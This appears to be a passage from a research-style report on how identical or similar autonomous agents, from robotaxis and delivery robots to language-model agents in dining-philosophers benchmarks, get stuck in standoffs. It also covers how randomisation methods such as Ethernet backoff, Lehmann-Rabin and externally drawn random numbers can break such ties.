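| Two delivery robots, Hollywood, April 2026 | Apparently one company | Fair: one video | Possibly a symmetric standoff |
| Six delivery robots, Dallas, undated | Unknown | Weak: one video | Unknown |

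Three Waymos got stuck on a dead-end street in San Francisco after two of them made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to a Waymo statement reported in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The third car was coming downhill and couldn't get through. The local news site SFist adds that one of the cars announced aloud that it couldn't move and that help was coming. All three cars ran the same driving software, but the contact makes the incident a weaker example of a symmetric standoff than it first appears.

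This looks more like a breakdown than a standoff. The two cars that touched seem to have stopped because of the contact and were waiting for staff, so either would probably have stayed put even if the other had driven away. The third car was simply blocked. A coordination failure may have come first, since two cars that turn into the same space have both chosen Go, but Waymo's statement doesn't settle whether that happened.

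The driving error in Austin left the Cybercab stuck in much the same way as a robot in the corridor. The Cybercab and the wrong-lane Waymo each blocked the other's path, and the second Waymo, behind the Cybercab, kept it from reversing. Alvarez doesn't say how long the standoff lasted or how it ended. The obvious solution was for one of the Waymos, both owned by the same company, to back up.

The closest case to a true symmetric standoff happened in Hollywood. *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* (Landymore, 2026) describes two delivery robots, apparently both from Serve Robotics, that came face to face on a pavement and stopped. After about half a minute, one backed out. We would expect this from a standoff between copies if something eventually breaks the tie, such as a random delay, a difference in position or a remote operator.

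However, police officers and paramedics were treating a man right beside the robots, and the second robot stayed after the first had left. It moved only when the paramedics wheeled the man away, about three minutes later. At least one of the robots therefore had another reason to stand still.

There is too little information about the Dallas case to classify it. 92.9 NiN's *Dallas Delivery Robots Get Stuck in the World's Tiniest Traffic Jam* describes a video of six delivery robots at a standstill after their paths crossed, on a pavement that seemed to have plenty of room. If there was room, the robots' software is a more likely cause than a lack of space. But the article gives no explanation from the operator, and the robots could just as well have lost their network connection.

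### When the remote helpers can't keep up

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who advise a car when it meets something unusual. A staff member who can see both cars in a standoff can resolve it by picking one to go first, provided someone is free to answer.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymos stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Smith quotes the company's explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

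A backlog like this can make itself worse, because each waiting car may block others, which then send requests of their own. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute but 12 arrive. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait six minutes for an answer.

Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which makes the order in which staff respond to them important. If car A is blocking car B and staff respond to B first, B still can't move. Staff have to start with A, but they can know this only if their system records which cars are blocking which. Smith argues that this is difficult for a company that treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of one system.

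The worst version would be a deadlock in exactly Coffman's sense. This could happen if one person is on duty and stays with each car until it moves. Car A would block the road while waiting for the person, and car B would occupy the person while waiting for the road. The company could break this deadlock by letting the person put B on hold to help A.

Smith suspects that robotaxi companies in general are poor at sorting and reassigning requests when too many come in, which could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. He calls this speculation. He also suggests that the power cut may have disrupted the cars' wireless links, or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the claim of a backlog but doesn't cover how well the company managed the queue.

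A shortage of help was the main cause of these jams, and better turn-taking between the cars would not have shortened the queue for it. Shared software still made the jams worse, though in a different way from the standoffs above, because many cars responded to the same unfamiliar scene by sending the same request on the same day. A mixture of companies would spread the requests over several control rooms but make a face-to-face standoff harder to clear. Each car's request would go to its own company, and two helpers who can't talk to each other could both tell their cars to wait.

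## How often do language-model agents get stuck?

Researchers can put a team of language-model agents into the same standoff dozens of times, so failure rates are much easier to measure for them than for robotaxis. The measurements come from small games, not working software. Failure rates range from near zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model and the rules of the game. Most experiments use copies of one model, but one large study also compares different models.

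### The dining philosophers problem

The standard test is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised to study deadlock. Several philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down after the meal. If they all pick up their left forks at once, no forks remain, and each philosopher waits for a neighbour's. This is the same circular wait as between two robots in a corridor, but with more parties.

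The dining philosophers have an easy splitting task, because they can't deadlock if even one of them waits or reaches for the other fork first.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) seated five copies of a model at this table. In each step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and two forks. An agent that holds both forks at the end of a step eats automatically. An episode (one run of the game) lasts up to 30 steps. In the main condition, all five agents act at once and can't exchange messages. Brackets in the results table give 95% confidence intervals.

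| Agent | Episodes | Deadlock, all at once | Meals per step | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.303 | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.446 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 0.455 | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 0.437 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.112 |
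| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.271 | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.057 |

When all five agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than agents that picked their actions at random. For GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance, because its interval overlaps the one for random play. Deadlocking less did not mean eating more, since GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok all ate about 50% more than the random agents.

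The benchmark also records a deadlock as soon as every fork is held and no agent has two. Any agent could still put its fork down in the next step, so some of the recorded deadlocks might have cleared up.

Taking turns should help, since the schedule puts the agents in different situations. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of episodes, apparently because it waited too much. In those episodes, the Claude agents alternated between waiting and reaching for forks to no effect, and none of them let go of a fork. About 36% of their actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini in its deadlock-free episodes. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because agents that are already stuck may wait more.

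### What got Gemini unstuck

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, in different environments. In all the conditions below, copies of the model act at the same time.

| Condition | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| Prompt that gives no goal | 20 | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 |
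| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Prompt to vary the timing | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Ordering rule | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 |
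| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

One round of messages made no detectable difference, probably because copies tend to announce the same plan at the same moment. With three rounds, an agent can see that its plan clashes with a neighbour's and change it before any agent picks up a fork. About 76% of the time, the agents then did what they had announced. Using three rounds took four to five times as many calls to the model.

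The ordering rule tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it waits without a fork, so the philosophers can't all end up holding one fork and waiting for another. This rule produced the most meals of any five-agent condition, but also the most unequal sharing. All 20 runs had the same number of meals and the same fairness score. They may be little more than one episode repeated, which would make the confidence interval less informative than it seems, because it treats them as independent.

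The prediction prompt may succeed because it also advises the agents to consider waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once. If each copy follows that advice only some of the time, the copies rarely all grab together. Prediction alone should leave copies in a splitting task endlessly revising their choices, as each responds to what it expects the others to do. The experiment can't separate the effect of prediction from the effect of the hint.

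Ten agents did better than five for a similar reason. A full deadlock requires all ten to hold exactly one fork at the same moment, so a single exception prevents it. Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate also fell, from 76.7% to 16.7%. This is compatible with the earlier result that splitting gets harder in larger groups, because that result concerned tasks where every agent has to choose a different target.

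### Problems with the benchmark

When two agents in DPBench reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. The agents' prompts also give them different names, which an agent could use to choose a different role from the others. Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the system as symmetric, but both features distinguish the agents. Two cars at a gap have no such priority rule, so the benchmark may understate how often truly symmetric agents would get stuck.

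The description of the random-timing condition is inconsistent. The prompt in the appendix advises every agent to wait a turn or two now and then before grabbing. The results section attributes the low number of meals to an "asymmetric rule" that holds back philosopher 0, but no such rule appears in the prompt. If the appendix is right, the condition tests randomness, but not alone, because the prompt also explains that deadlock occurs if everyone grabs at the same time. The agents in this condition ate no more than the agents that acted at random.

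A more serious problem is that the turn-taking results conflict with the paper's own definition of deadlock. The paper counts an episode as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. GPT-5.2 has a reported deadlock rate of 0%, but it averaged only 3.5 meals per episode among five philosophers, so at least one philosopher usually ate nothing.

Gemini's turn-taking score is stranger still. Its agents averaged 1.7 meals per episode, fewer than the 2.3 for Claude, which has a reported deadlock rate of 60%. The fairness scores show what happened:

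1. An episode in which nobody eats has a fairness score of 1, since everyone is equally hungry.
2. An episode with *k* meals, where *k* is less than five, can score at most *k*/5, because at least 5 − *k* philosophers get nothing.
3. If somebody had eaten in every episode, an average of 1.7 meals would cap the average score at about 0.34.
4. Gemini's average score was 0.746, so at least 40% of its episodes must have ended without a single meal.

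Gemini's 0% therefore means that its agents avoided the circular wait, not that they coordinated well. Limited time may partly explain this. The paper describes turn-taking in two ways. In one, only one philosopher acts per step, so each agent would get just six turns in 30 steps. The low meal counts fit this version better. Claude's waiting habit may be real, but the difference between 60% and 0% doesn't reliably measure it.

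### Newer models, shuffled turns

In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested newer models in June 2026. Copies of one model again shared the table, but they acted one at a time, in an order that changed every round. Eating was now a separate action, so a meal took at least three turns. Each agent had five turns, so no agent could eat more than once. Each model played 30 episodes with five philosophers.

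| Model | Deadlock | Average meals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

Mistral-Small seldom deadlocked, but its agents never ate. Only about 6% of their actions were deliberate waits, so this looks like a livelock, although the paper doesn't report what the agents did instead of eating. Mistral-Small still earned a higher overall score than Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, because the scoring formula gives a large bonus for avoiding deadlock and doesn't require a meal. Another small model scored a perfect 1.0 when the software failed to read any of its actions, so deadlock rates alone can't be used to distinguish cooperation from inactivity.

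The agents still deadlocked even though the shuffled order broke the tie between them. An agent that finds its right fork taken and its left fork free may reasonably pick up the left one. It can't see the rest of the table, so it doesn't know whether it is the second agent to do this or the fifth. Although the agents were in different situations, their shared habit of taking the free fork was enough to leave each one holding a fork its neighbor needed.

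These results can't establish whether newer models get stuck more or less often. Claude's rate of getting stuck fell from 55% or 60% to 10%, but compared with the earlier turn-taking results, GPT's rose from 0% to 53% and Gemini's from 0% to 30%. The prompts, actions and time limits also changed between the two experiments, and the earlier Gemini was a smaller Flash model.

### One-shot games and shared capacity

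The August 2026 experiment by Sinishaw and colleagues removed turns and history. Several open-weight models did badly at splitting, but the two hosted models did far better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna in four.

It is unclear whether the labels Player 1 and Player 2 gave the hosted models a cue. The methods section mentions the labels, but the discussion attributes the failures to split to the lack of any "player index to break the tie", and the paper doesn't print the prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action names to remove one source of bias, but this would not hide the players' numbers.

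Size did not predict success among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Most of them fell below the equilibrium in team games with three actions. Cost kept the hosted models out of the team games, so their good results cover only pairs.

A standoff can also happen when all the agents go at once. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as electricity, that could serve only one or two of them. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25%, because three or four agents go in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes.

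Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other conditions varied along with model size, so their comparison of large and small models is weak. Personality instructions had a large effect. In groups of three with one place, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. It is unclear from the paper whether the agents in a group ran the same model, so we can't tell from its figures whether mixing models helps.

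### Late-2026 models that draw the same lot

The most recent evidence concerns models that try to randomise but end up making the same choices. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave four copies of a model a simple task in which about a third of the group should take part. The agents couldn't communicate. The group's loss was (*f* − 1/3)², where *f* is the fraction that took part.

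If the four agents decide independently, each with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056. If they all do the same thing, it is four times as high, at 0.222. Copies of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to 0.056 when each agent had its own random identifier, a long string of digits like those software uses to label records. When all four saw the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of the GPT groups and 88% of the Gemini groups, compared with about 20% if they had chosen independently.

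The agents seem to have used the identifier as a random number to decide whether to take part. Their choices mostly fit a rule of taking part if that number falls in the lowest third of the possible range. This works well if every agent has a different identifier, but agents with the same identifier all make the same choice. Different identifiers can also fail if their values are too close. One common type begins with the time of its creation, so identifiers created at the same moment have nearly the same value. With these, more than 90% of the agents took part.

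Explicitly telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem, but 61% and 69% of the groups with a shared identifier still acted in unison. When the same string was labeled as a record's identifier instead of the agent's own, unison among the GPT-6 Sol copies fell to 59%, while the Gemini agents mostly stopped taking part. Software agents working on the same request will often see the same record number, so this kind of failure could easily occur outside the laboratory.

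### Are different models different enough?

Ezaki and colleagues compared how models from different companies responded to the same identifiers, though they didn't test mixed groups. For targets between a fifth and a third, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, against 53% expected by chance. These models apparently followed the same rule, even though OpenAI and Google train them separately. Models that followed other rules agreed less.

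Several studies suggest that such similarity is widespread. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models were more alike, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models in October 2026 and found that those failing a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

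Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so a fair measure has to remove that effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Take two models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 81%, of the questions. If they actually agreed on 90%, their similarity would be about 0.46. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

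Exam questions are only indirect evidence about standoffs, because some wrong answers are tempting for good reasons. Open-ended requests are more direct evidence, since they have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar in meaning different models' answers to such requests were, and found average scores of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

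Those scores are less striking than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even if they express different ideas. They concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind. But they also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Such a strong focal point would seriously handicap agents that had to give different answers.

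Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues provide the best direct test in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to differ from it. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Partners | Any answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
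|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Using different models instead of copies of the same model removed about two thirds of the collisions but made matching worse. There were still more than twice as many collisions as among people. Yuan and colleagues similarly found, in their benchmark DivvyBench, that mixed pairs usually split better than copies.

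The 9% is probably too optimistic for a standoff at a gap. An agent naming a city can avoid matching an unfamiliar agent by picking an obscure one from thousands. When the only choices are Go and Yield, two different models escape reliably only if one tends to go and the other tends to yield, and the similarity studies give little reason to count on that.

### Does the protocol or the model decide?

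Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude from DPBench that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. Their evidence shows that the setup can be decisive, since the same Gemini model's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0% when the setup changed. But it doesn't show that the model is unimportant. Under identical conditions, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%, and the intervals for those rates are far apart. They tested the new prompts and extra rounds of messages only on Gemini.

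Other experiments also found large differences between models under the same rules. Ballestero and colleagues told copies of the same model to give different answers. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Models that reason step by step did better on average. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, groups of GPT-6 Luna with a shared identifier acted in unison 33% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-6 Sol. Both the model and the rules therefore matter, and a better model may not make up for bad rules.

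Hasan and BusiReddyGari also use "protocol" broadly, to include the prompt, the schedule and the size of the group. Their ordering rule worked because one team wrote it into every agent's instructions. No single team writes the instructions for agents from different developers, so of the fixes in DPBench, these agents are least likely to have the ordering rule, which was the easiest and most productive.

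Agents that share a channel and a language can use messages without having agreed on a rule. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), models from four different families played a stag hunt, a matching game in which cooperation has the best outcome but is risky. They never succeeded without messages, but with one-word messages they succeeded in slightly more than half of their attempts, mostly by sending the word "stag". One word can be enough in a matching task because every agent can send the same one. In a splitting task, the agents must settle on different plans. Gemini needed more than one round of messages to do this, and DPBench tested those longer exchanges only between copies of the same model.

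## How well does randomness break a tie?

In a single round of the passing game, if two vehicles each go with probability *p*, they pass with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/2. But the vehicles can keep trying, and with *p* = 1/2 they need two rounds on average. The chance that they are still stuck halves with every round, to about 3% after five rounds and 0.1% after ten.

At *p* = 1/2, half of the failed rounds are clashes, in which both vehicles go. A lower *p* makes clashes rarer but the wait longer. The vehicles need 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) rounds on average and clash with probability *p*² in each round, so an encounter averages *p*/(2(1 − *p*)) clashes.

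| Chance that each goes, *p* | Average number of rounds | Average number of clashes | Still stuck after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.06 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 0.005 | 82% |

In the last row, only about one encounter in 200 includes a clash. But if a round lasts two seconds, the vehicles take an average of 1 minute and 40 seconds to get through.

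### Larger groups of unknown size

Suppose *N* agents compete for one turn and each goes with probability *p*. The chance that exactly one goes is *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), which is highest when *p* = 1/*N*. For five agents, the best chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%. As in Hofstadter's telegram puzzle, this chance falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the group grows. A large group therefore needs fewer than three rounds on average to pick one member, compared with two for a pair.

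That holds only if the agents know roughly how many of them there are. If twenty agents each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go, exactly one goes in 0.002% of rounds, so they need about 52,000 rounds on average.

Agents that don't know *N* can try a range of probabilities, starting at *p* = 1/2 and halving it after every failed round. Whatever the size of the group, one of these probabilities will be close to 1/*N*. For twenty agents, the chance of success is almost zero in the first round, then 2%, 20%, 37% and 34%. Together, these five rounds give them a 67% chance of picking someone, and they can start again from 1/2 if they fail.

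### Ethernet's backoff

Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks, uses a similar trick. In its original form, many machines shared one cable, and two messages sent at once ruined each other. After a message's *k*th collision, the machine draws a whole number between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1 and waits that many time slots before trying again. The range stops growing after ten collisions, and the machine gives up after 16. Here is a short trace with two machines, A and B:

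1. A and B send at the same moment and collide. Each draws 0 or 1. Both draw 1, wait one slot and collide again.
2. Each now draws a number from 0 to 3. Both draw 2, wait two slots and collide a third time.
3. Each draws a number from 0 to 7. A draws 5 and B draws 1. B sends after one slot, and A finds the cable busy and waits until B has finished.

The two machines draw the same number with probability 1/2 after the first collision, 1/4 after the second and 1/8 after the third. The chance of four equal draws in a row is 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance that ten rounds of coin tossing all fail to break the tie. The machines don't have to count their rivals, because repeated collisions are a sign that there are many.

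Backoff is much harder to analyze when new messages never stop arriving. A backoff rule is stable if the queue of waiting messages keeps emptying, with a finite average time between empty moments. In 1987 David Aldous proved that doubling the wait after each collision is unstable at any arrival rate, however low, and conjectured that every other backoff rule is too. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026) proved the conjecture in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols*.

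In outline, messages that have collided *k* times form a group, and each member tries again with probability 1/*W* per step. If new messages arrive at a rate of *λ* per step and few get through, the group grows to about *λW* members, so an average of *λ* of them send in each step, however large *W* is. Longer waits therefore don't reduce the traffic from a full group, and the next group fills up in turn. With *λ* = 0.1 and 50 full groups, about five messages go out per step. Exactly one goes out in only 3% of steps, far too few to keep up with the arrivals. The full proof runs to nearly 150 pages, mainly because under some rules the traffic almost stops from time to time before building up again.

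Ethernet avoids this problem in two ways, as Goldberg and Lapinskas explain. It drops messages after 16 collisions, which makes any backoff rule stable. It also limited the network to 1,024 machines, each with its own queue, which bounds the number of competing senders. Håstad, Leighton and Rogoff showed that with a fixed number of queues, doubling the wait can still fail when the load exceeds half of capacity. Polynomial backoff, which lengthens the waits more slowly, is stable at any load below capacity.

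A few vehicles at a gap are also a fixed group, so the instability theorem is no reason for them to avoid backoff. The theorem matters more for online services that an endless stream of new software agents tries to use. All these results assume that every machine follows the same rule, so they don't cover groups whose members use different methods.

### The dining philosophers with a coin

Lehmann and Rabin used randomness in 1981 to solve the dining philosophers problem. As *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* recounts, they proved that no deterministic method works if the philosophers are identical and nothing central controls them. Their randomised method gives every philosopher the same instructions:

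1. Toss a coin to choose the left or right fork.
2. Wait until that fork is free and pick it up.
3. Check the other fork once. If it is free, pick it up and eat.
4. If it isn't free, put the first fork down and go back to step 1.

Step 4 prevents the circular wait, because nobody holds one fork while waiting for another. Without the coin, the philosophers could still pick up their left forks together, put them down together and repeat this forever. Five coins all land the same way only one time in 16. In every other case, at least one pair of neighbours reach away from each other and leave the fork between them free.

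With probability 1, whenever somebody is hungry, somebody eventually eats. This holds even if a hostile scheduler sees every past toss and decides who moves next. Lynch, Saias and Segala, in *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms*, put numbers on the guarantee. They assumed that every philosopher who is ready to act does so within one unit of time. From any state in which somebody is hungry, there is then at least a 1/8 chance that somebody eats within 13 units. The 1/8 is the product of two lower bounds:

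- With probability at least 1/2, the tosses leave some philosopher whose second fork no neighbour is about to claim.
- From there, with probability at least 1/4, that philosopher or a neighbour gets both forks.

The average wait is at most 63 units, a ceiling that Lynch and colleagues say a finer analysis could easily lower.

The guarantee is only that some philosopher eats, so one can go hungry while the others eat. It also applies only to a ring. For other layouts, *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* proposes that philosophers assign random numbers to their forks and order the forks by those numbers. DPBench's random-timing prompt was a looser use of chance, since it varied when the agents reached for a fork, not which one.

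### What randomness costs

Random choice achieves only some of the gain that clearly assigned roles would bring. In Ezaki and colleagues' group task, about a third of the four agents should take part. Independent random choices give an average loss of 0.056, and naming one agent to take part would cut that to 0.007, an eighth as much.

Randomness can also be unfair. With a fair coin, a given car has a 1 in 32 chance of losing five encounters in a row. Ethernet's rule makes losing streaks longer, because a machine that gets through resets its collision count for its next message. Suppose machine A gets through before machine B, then collides with B again when sending another message. A draws a number from 0 to 1 and B draws one from 0 to 3, so A is five times as likely as B to get the lower number. If B loses again, the odds in the next contest are 13 to 1 in A's favor.

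The bigger problem for vehicles is that a collision can injure people, whereas one on the original Ethernet wasted some tens of microseconds. A safer design has each car wait a random time and keep watching the other. The two cars described earlier each waited exactly three seconds and then set off together. If each instead waits a random time of up to three seconds, and takes half a second to detect movement, they still set off together in 31% of attempts. With waits of up to ten seconds, that falls to 10%, and the first car sets off after 3.3 seconds on average. At walking pace, cars that set off together can simply brake, but at a blind crossing, where neither can see the other start, a random attempt risks a crash.

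Randomness makes matching harder, because copies that follow the same fixed rule would otherwise be certain to choose alike. Ballestero and colleagues found the same trade-off in language models. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, agents that had to give different answers did better and agents that had to match did worse. Even at extreme temperatures, the models were worse than people at giving different answers. An agent that can't tell whether it needs to match or differ therefore can't safely default to randomising.

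### Can a language model toss a coin?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The randomness therefore applies to pieces of text, not to actions. A model that should go half the time has to give the text that means "go" a probability of one half, and most models are bad at this.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven models to simulate a coin that lands on 1 in 70% of tosses. They asked each model 1,000 times, in separate conversations. Eight of the eleven missed the target by 27 to 32 percentage points, roughly the error from always answering 1. When the models instead wrote all 1,000 outcomes in one reply, the largest error among them was 16 points, probably because each model could see its earlier answers and correct for them.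 Agents in a standoff face the harder case, because each chooses in a separate conversation.

Models can usually identify the right probabilities. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, found that Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, could judge quite well whether a list of outcomes came from a given coin, but its own tosses failed the same test. Across coins of every bias, its tosses were off by 25 points on average when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed from model to model, and longer reasoning did not reliably fix the problem.

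Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server 70% of the time, another 30%, and the other two almost never. At those rates, two copies trying to choose different servers would pick the same one 58% of the time, compared with 25% if each chose evenly.

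In the August 2026 games, Sinishaw and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each model to state its probabilities and calculating the payoff from them. Several models scored very low in the splitting game, which must therefore be because they stated lopsided probabilities, not because of poor random sampling.

Raising the temperature doesn't help much. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for a random digit at temperatures from 0 to 2, and it still chose 5 and 7 most often. At temperatures above 2, the digits were more evenly spread but still failed the statistical tests, and more and more of the answers were malformed. One likely reason is that a reasoning model settles on a digit while it is still thinking, so sampling the final answer adds little randomness.

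The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may be part of the cause. Before this training, the open-weight model OLMo 3 gave each digit a probability between about 6% and 14%. Afterwards, it gave 3 a probability of 69%.

### Drawing the number outside the model

Models are much better at using a random number than at producing one. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a random digit. The digits from every version with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for an even spread. In the group task, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, and in all 768 answers, three recent models took part exactly when the number was below 1/3. For a standoff, ordinary code could draw the number, put it in the prompt, and tell the agent to go if it is below one half.

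Letting the model write and run the code itself is riskier. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini's code called a proper random number generator, but the environment that ran it seemed to use the same seed (starting value) every time. A generator with a fixed seed always gives the same sequence. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed helped, but calls made at almost the same moment still favoured certain numbers, and agents in a standoff often act that close together.

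In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model randomize without outside help. They tell it to write a random string and then compute its choice from that string, for example by adding up the character codes and checking whether the sum is odd or even. This works because the small amount of randomness in each character adds up. If each character independently has only a 10% chance of having an odd code, the sum of 20 characters is even 50.6% of the time, which is nearly a fair coin.

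Without the string method, DeepSeek-R1's attempts to simulate a fair coin were about as far off as a coin that lands on the same side three times in four. The method cut this deviation by 92%. Most of the other models tested also improved, though QwQ-32B, which was already close to fair, got slightly worse. Misaki and Akiba tested one model at a time, but they repeated the same prompt, so the improvement should carry over to copies of a model in identical positions.

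*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes a method that needs only a prompt. It objects that a model that has to call an outside generator has merely memorised the vocabulary of probability. That may be a fair criticism of the model's abilities, but it matters little for standoffs. Two stuck agents need to act differently, and either the model or a line of code can supply the randomness.

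### When both coins land the same way

A biased coin does less harm than one might expect. If two agents each go 70% of the time and choose independently, they still pass in 42% of rounds, compared with 50% for fair coins. Correlation is much worse. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two choices, the chance that exactly one agent goes is

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*).

With fair coins and a correlation of 0.9, the agents pass in 5% of rounds and need 20 rounds on average. With a correlation of 1, they never pass, because they always make the same choice. Each agent still goes half the time, so a developer who counted only one agent's choices would not detect the correlation.

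The copies that shared an identifier failed this way, although each took part at about the right rate overall. When Ezaki and colleagues gave a model the same prompt twice, the models that relied most on the identifier repeated their answer in 78% to 92% of cases, whereas independent draws would have agreed about half the time. OpenAI's system reported a temperature of 1.0 for its models, so the usual sampling randomness didn't make the copies independent. To catch this fault, a developer has to repeat one situation many times, because an average over different situations hides it.

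The order in which agents act can also make fair coin tosses correlated. In an example from Lynch and colleagues, a scheduler lets Q toss only if P's coin has landed heads. Among the runs in which both toss, P gets heads and Q gets tails half the time, rather than a quarter. Similarly, if one robot tosses only after seeing the other move, calculations that assume independent tosses no longer apply.

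Private random numbers suit agents from different companies because the agents don't have to agree on a message format or even know that the other is tossing a coin. A fair coin breaks the tie half the time against any partner whose choice is independent of it. But different training alone doesn't ensure independence, as the close agreement between GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models showed, so each company has to supply its own random numbers.

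### LoopBench

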